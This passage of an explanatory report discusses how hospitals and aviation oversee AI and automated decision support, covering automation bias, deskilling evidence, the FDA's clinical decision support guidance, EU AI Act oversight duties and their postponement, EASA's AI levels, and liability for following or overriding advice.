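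The opposite error makes a harmful model look accurate. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that can take over the work of the lungs, from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient, so he doesn't get ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction for the next similar patient falls to 0%. Tracking accuracy would never expose this fault, so somebody has to ask whether those patients might have lived with treatment.

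### "Not reported" and "absent"

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved physicians in development and testing. Yesil writes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but the lack of reported clinician oversight doesn't show that there was no monitoring.

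A paper written soon after launch may leave out a committee that had barely started work, and researchers interested in accuracy may not think a monthly meeting is worth mentioning. A hospital could also have analysts tracking the model without any formal role for clinicians. Michigan's committee and the nurses at Duke Raleigh who compare pages with notes show that some hospitals do check. The sample of 12 deployments is also small. If one in five had a formal mechanism, a random dozen would include none about 7% of the time.

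The lack of reporting on these checks is still a bad sign. Only four of the 50 studies covered by *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) documented how often staff overrode alerts, a figure that many hospitals could get from their software logs. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded. A survey could settle whether hospitals check their models by asking each one who is in charge of the model, when they last reviewed it and what they changed as a result.

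### What airlines do between flights

Aviation has had checks of this kind for decades, mostly for conventional automation. American pilots and controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate pilots or controllers, and the FAA generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. A nurse who wants to report that she dismissed a true alert usually has to tell her employer, without similar protection from penalties. But even a good reporting system collects only what somebody noticed, so it can't measure how often a fault occurs.

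Airlines fill part of that gap by downloading data from routine flights and searching them for problems, such as a slow response to a TCAS directive. They can also judge the warning itself more easily than hospitals can. After a pilot obeys an instruction to climb, an analyst can calculate roughly how close the aircraft would have come if the pilot had flown straight on. Nobody can calculate so precisely what would have happened to a patient who received fluids if doctors had withheld them.

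Data prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, but the helicopter route was still open when flight 5342 came in to land.

Airline pilots also return to the simulator regularly, often every six months, to practise failures they may never meet in flight. A hospital could similarly run a simulated shift in which the sepsis score is wrong for one patient and missing for another.

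### Do skills fade?

Aviation professionals surveyed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) worried that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks. Their opinions were about hypothetical systems, so the survey isn't evidence that anyone had lost skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a problem for oversight, which depends mostly on the mental work, as it did for the crew of Air France 447.

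The best-known medical evidence on whether using AI erodes physicians' skills comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Physicians found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI may not have caused the whole fall. Colonoscopy isn't an emergency, but a physician who gets used to a box marking the suspicious area could plausibly search less carefully in any setting.

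Practice without automation probably helps, but routine drills have limits. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 pilots on emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. A hospital that warns its nurses that the score will be down may therefore learn little about how they would cope if it failed unexpectedly.

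Hospitals can also measure clinicians' unaided skill during ordinary work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that clinicians record their judgement before seeing the model's output, and that reviewers watch for a rise in cases where both clinician and model were wrong. On a ward, nurses could list the patients who worry them at the start of a shift, before opening the model's scores. Suppose a model misses 20 deteriorating patients a year. If nurses used to list 12 of them and now list 6, the ward has become less safe even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

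## What do regulators require when there is little time for a human check?

Hospitals that review overrides or test their nurses' unaided judgement largely do so by choice. A regulator worried about hurried human checks can require more evidence about the software before anyone uses it. It can also require developers and hospitals to give the person checking the software a better chance of catching an error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly relies on requiring evidence. The European Union's AI Act does both, but its oversight rules won't apply to any hospital system before December 2027. Europe's aviation rules for machine learning are still drafts.

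### Why the FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a medical device

American law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance dated January 29, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
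2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA holds that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

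The FDA's examples give some idea of which software it regulates as a device. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the software predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can also avoid the rules, but not if it does so for back pain after an injury. Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device.

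The law firm Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The agency seems to read the term broadly. It counts sepsis alerts, which a ward nurse may have ten minutes to look into, and software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance also kept urgent software under regulation, but under the third criterion. Critics objected that the law doesn't mention urgency in that criterion. On January 6, 2026, the FDA moved the limit to the fourth criterion, though National Law Review noted that the old reasoning remained in at least one place, perhaps by mistake. In the January 29 version, the FDA deleted references to time-critical decisions from two pages.

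As Covington says, the overall approach has not changed, and a sepsis alarm is a device under both the old and the new reasoning. The new reasoning fits the law better, though, because the law's fourth criterion is about whether a clinician can review the advice.

In 2022 the FDA wanted exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, so it doesn't qualify.

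The FDA's second reason for the limit is that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls this controversial because physicians make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics article. The complaint is fair, and experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. But the FDA can justify the limit without claiming that urgency increases bias, because a clinician who has no time to look at the basis for a recommendation can't review it.

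### What device status leaves to the hospital

When software counts as a medical device, the FDA can demand evidence from the developer, often before the software goes on sale, but this doesn't give the nurse any more time. The FDA's guidance is written for industry and its own staff, and it isn't binding. It sets no limit on how many alerts a nurse may receive and no minimum share of errors that she must catch. An alert that does well in the developer's tests can therefore still reach a nurse who is busy with another patient.

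The guidance's most detailed advice on informing clinicians is for software whose developers don't want it regulated as a medical device. The FDA recommends that these developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the output show when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. A low sepsis score, for example, could mislead a nurse who doesn't know that the blood results never arrived. The FDA may ask for something similar when it reviews a device, but this guidance doesn't require it.

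### What the AI Act asks of developers and hospitals

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
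- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and record keeping, are met. It is supposed to provide extra protection, not substitute for a good model.

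Having the abilities on the list doesn't guarantee that anyone catches errors. Even if a developer explains a system's limits clearly, as Article 14 requires, users could still overlook them, as several pilots did when they chose Hanover.

The stop button doesn't suit every system either. An insulin pump can stop and sound an alarm, but shutting down a sepsis alert safely would have to include telling ward staff that the alert is off.

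The European Commission's *Article 26* says that deployers, which for a sepsis alert will usually mean the hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's medical device coordination group, warns that "deployer" doesn't mean the same as "user", the term in device law for the professional or patient who uses a device. A nurse therefore doesn't take on all of the hospital's duties by answering an alert.

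If Hart, the nurse in Henderson who refused to give the fluids, had been the assigned overseer in a European hospital under these rules, the hospital would have had to give him the authority to disregard the flag. But Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so the hospital could have instead assigned the charge nurse, who insisted on following the protocol.

Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough nurses to follow up the alerts, but a hospital could argue that training and a help desk are sufficient. The act requires a second person to confirm an output only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, so it doesn't require this for a recommendation to transfuse a child.

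### The dates have moved

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, including emergency call assessment, dispatch and triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
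| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Some tools could fall into either row. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, classify software that prioritises emergency department patients as high-risk, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. But RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a passage saying that triage systems may also be medical devices, in which case the later date could apply.

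A developer that has sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alert in 2029 that is exempt from the new requirements because another hospital bought the same model in July 2028. This gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, even when the model has drifted and needs changing. The strength of this incentive will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

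In the meantime, developers and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July regulation weakened this duty, so developers and hospitals no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

The rules for medical devices may change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices into the part of the act that already covers aviation. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that very little of the act would then apply to them, though it doesn't regard this as deregulation. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center notes that the Commission could introduce AI requirements later through device law. Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper against a similar amendment, that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk duties.

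That amendment failed. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the negotiators kept the AI Act and device law applying side by side. But the Commission's own proposal is still under consideration, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely retains it. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warned in response that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The committee's position isn't law, but a hospital planning for August 2028 can't be sure that Articles 14 and 26 will apply to its sepsis alert.

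### EASA's four levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into four levels by how software and people divide the work. EASA (2026) describes these levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts engine data in the background |
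| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration, also called human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changes the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies a cargo drone with nobody watching |

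The levels depend on who decides and acts, not on how much time the person has, so the level alone is a poor guide to whether a human check can work. A machine-learning system that issued collision-avoidance directives like those from TCAS would presumably count as Level 1 because the pilot still moves the controls, even though he must obey within five seconds. A Level 2 system that proposes a new cruising altitude could give him several minutes to object.

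EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would add detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to aviation rules in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are not yet binding, and EASA still described them as a proposal in September 2026.

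EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, the agency's technical guidance on AI, on June 3, 2026, and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be far away or absent, and to more kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Until formal rules exist, manufacturers seeking approval can use the previous issue, which EASA says is not definitive or detailed guidance.

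EASA's summary of its approach calls for a "clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery". A manufacturer would have to work out how the system alerts pilots, how they override it, and how they regain control afterwards. The summary doesn't specify how many seconds pilots should have for any of these.

Recovery is a useful addition to the AI Act's stop button because an aircraft can't halt safely in flight. When the autopilot disconnects, as it did on Air France 447, the pilots still have to fly the aircraft.

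EASA also says that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The FDA's exemption is similar in that both agencies want more evidence about the software when there is less human checking.

### One sepsis alert and one cockpit adviser

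The regimes overlap less than their similar language suggests. Two systems that illustrate this are a machine-learned sepsis alert like the one Hart received and a machine-learned version of the airport adviser that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| | Sepsis alert | Cockpit adviser |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | A device, if sold in the United States | Doesn't apply |
| AI Act | Probably high-risk in the EU. Articles 14 and 26 apply from August 2, 2028, unless the device reform removes them or the grace period covers the product | Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly |
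| EASA | Doesn't apply | Level 1 if the pilot chooses the airport, with only draft or non-binding AI guidance so far |

The AI Act affects the cockpit adviser indirectly. The Commission has to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules. Article 26 is in a separate section on the duties of developers and deployers, which NPA 2025-07 doesn't aim to implement. The adviser's manufacturer may therefore eventually have to meet something like Article 14, but the airline's duty to train its pilots will still come from ordinary aviation law.

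The FAA's traffic-planning tool SMART falls under none of the three regimes, since it isn't medical and manages American airspace.

### Is the clinician in the loop a flawed safeguard?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in BMJ Future Health in May 2026, argues against the idea that a clinician's review makes medical AI safe. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary and potentially harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

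Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. This assumes that clinicians already short of time and attention can treat patients and also reliably catch errors in software whose workings they can't see. In their view, the recommendation shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They add that the risk scores used in emergency departments are often developed locally and unregulated, so the clinician's review may be the main safeguard for some of the tools used in the most urgent care.

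The criticism fits the FDA's policy on exempt software better than its policy on urgent software. The agency leaves exempt software unregulated on the understanding that clinicians can review its advice, but regulates urgent software because it assumes they won't have time for a proper review. Even so, once an urgent device is in use, the clinician is usually still the last person who can stop a wrong output.

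There is a good case for keeping her review. She may have information the model lacks, as Hart did when he saw the catheter. Physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, though under easier conditions than in an emergency. Somebody still has to examine the patient and give the treatment, so abolishing the review would mean telling clinicians to ignore what they see.

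Most of the disagreement is about how much credit a regulator should give a developer for clinicians' review of a model's advice. Suppose one model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 40% of its errors, which leaves 30. A better model that is wrong in only 20 cases leaves fewer errors even if nobody checks it. Clinicians would have to catch 60% of the first model's errors to match that, and more if they also rejected some sound advice. If they caught 40% of the better model's errors, 12 would remain.

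Regulators should therefore keep the human review, but they should not accept a worse model because of it unless the developer has measured what errors clinicians catch under realistic time limits. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, quotes an expert named Walter with a similar complaint: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

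### Who is liable for following or overriding advice?

None of the three regimes establishes who must compensate an injured patient. The FDA's guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, and Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act only divide up the work of oversight.

Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether a clinician acted with reasonable care. Neither following the software nor relying on her own judgement is enough to show that she did. A physician who follows wrong advice may have to explain why she didn't notice the error, and one who overrides correct advice may have to explain why she rejected it. The endocrinologist's dilemma shows why overriding advice can feel more dangerous than following it, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a risk, not a court's decision. It remains unclear how far having only a few seconds' notice would excuse a physician.

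Others may be liable too. The EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, which should make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation from a developer. Courts may also consider how an employer staffed a shift. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, which had tolerated having only one controller working at night.

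In a dispute, the logs that Article 26 requires could show what the nurse saw and when. But patients often sue years later, and a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum six months may have deleted them by then.

Responsibility is clearer in aviation where a rule determines which instruction the operator must follow. A pilot who obeys a TCAS directive against a controller's instruction is doing what the rules require. Under international procedures, the controller is then not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre until the conflict is over. A nurse whose judgement conflicts with a protocol has no comparable rule. Aviation has no such rule for more independent AI either. EASA lists who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation as an open question for regulators.
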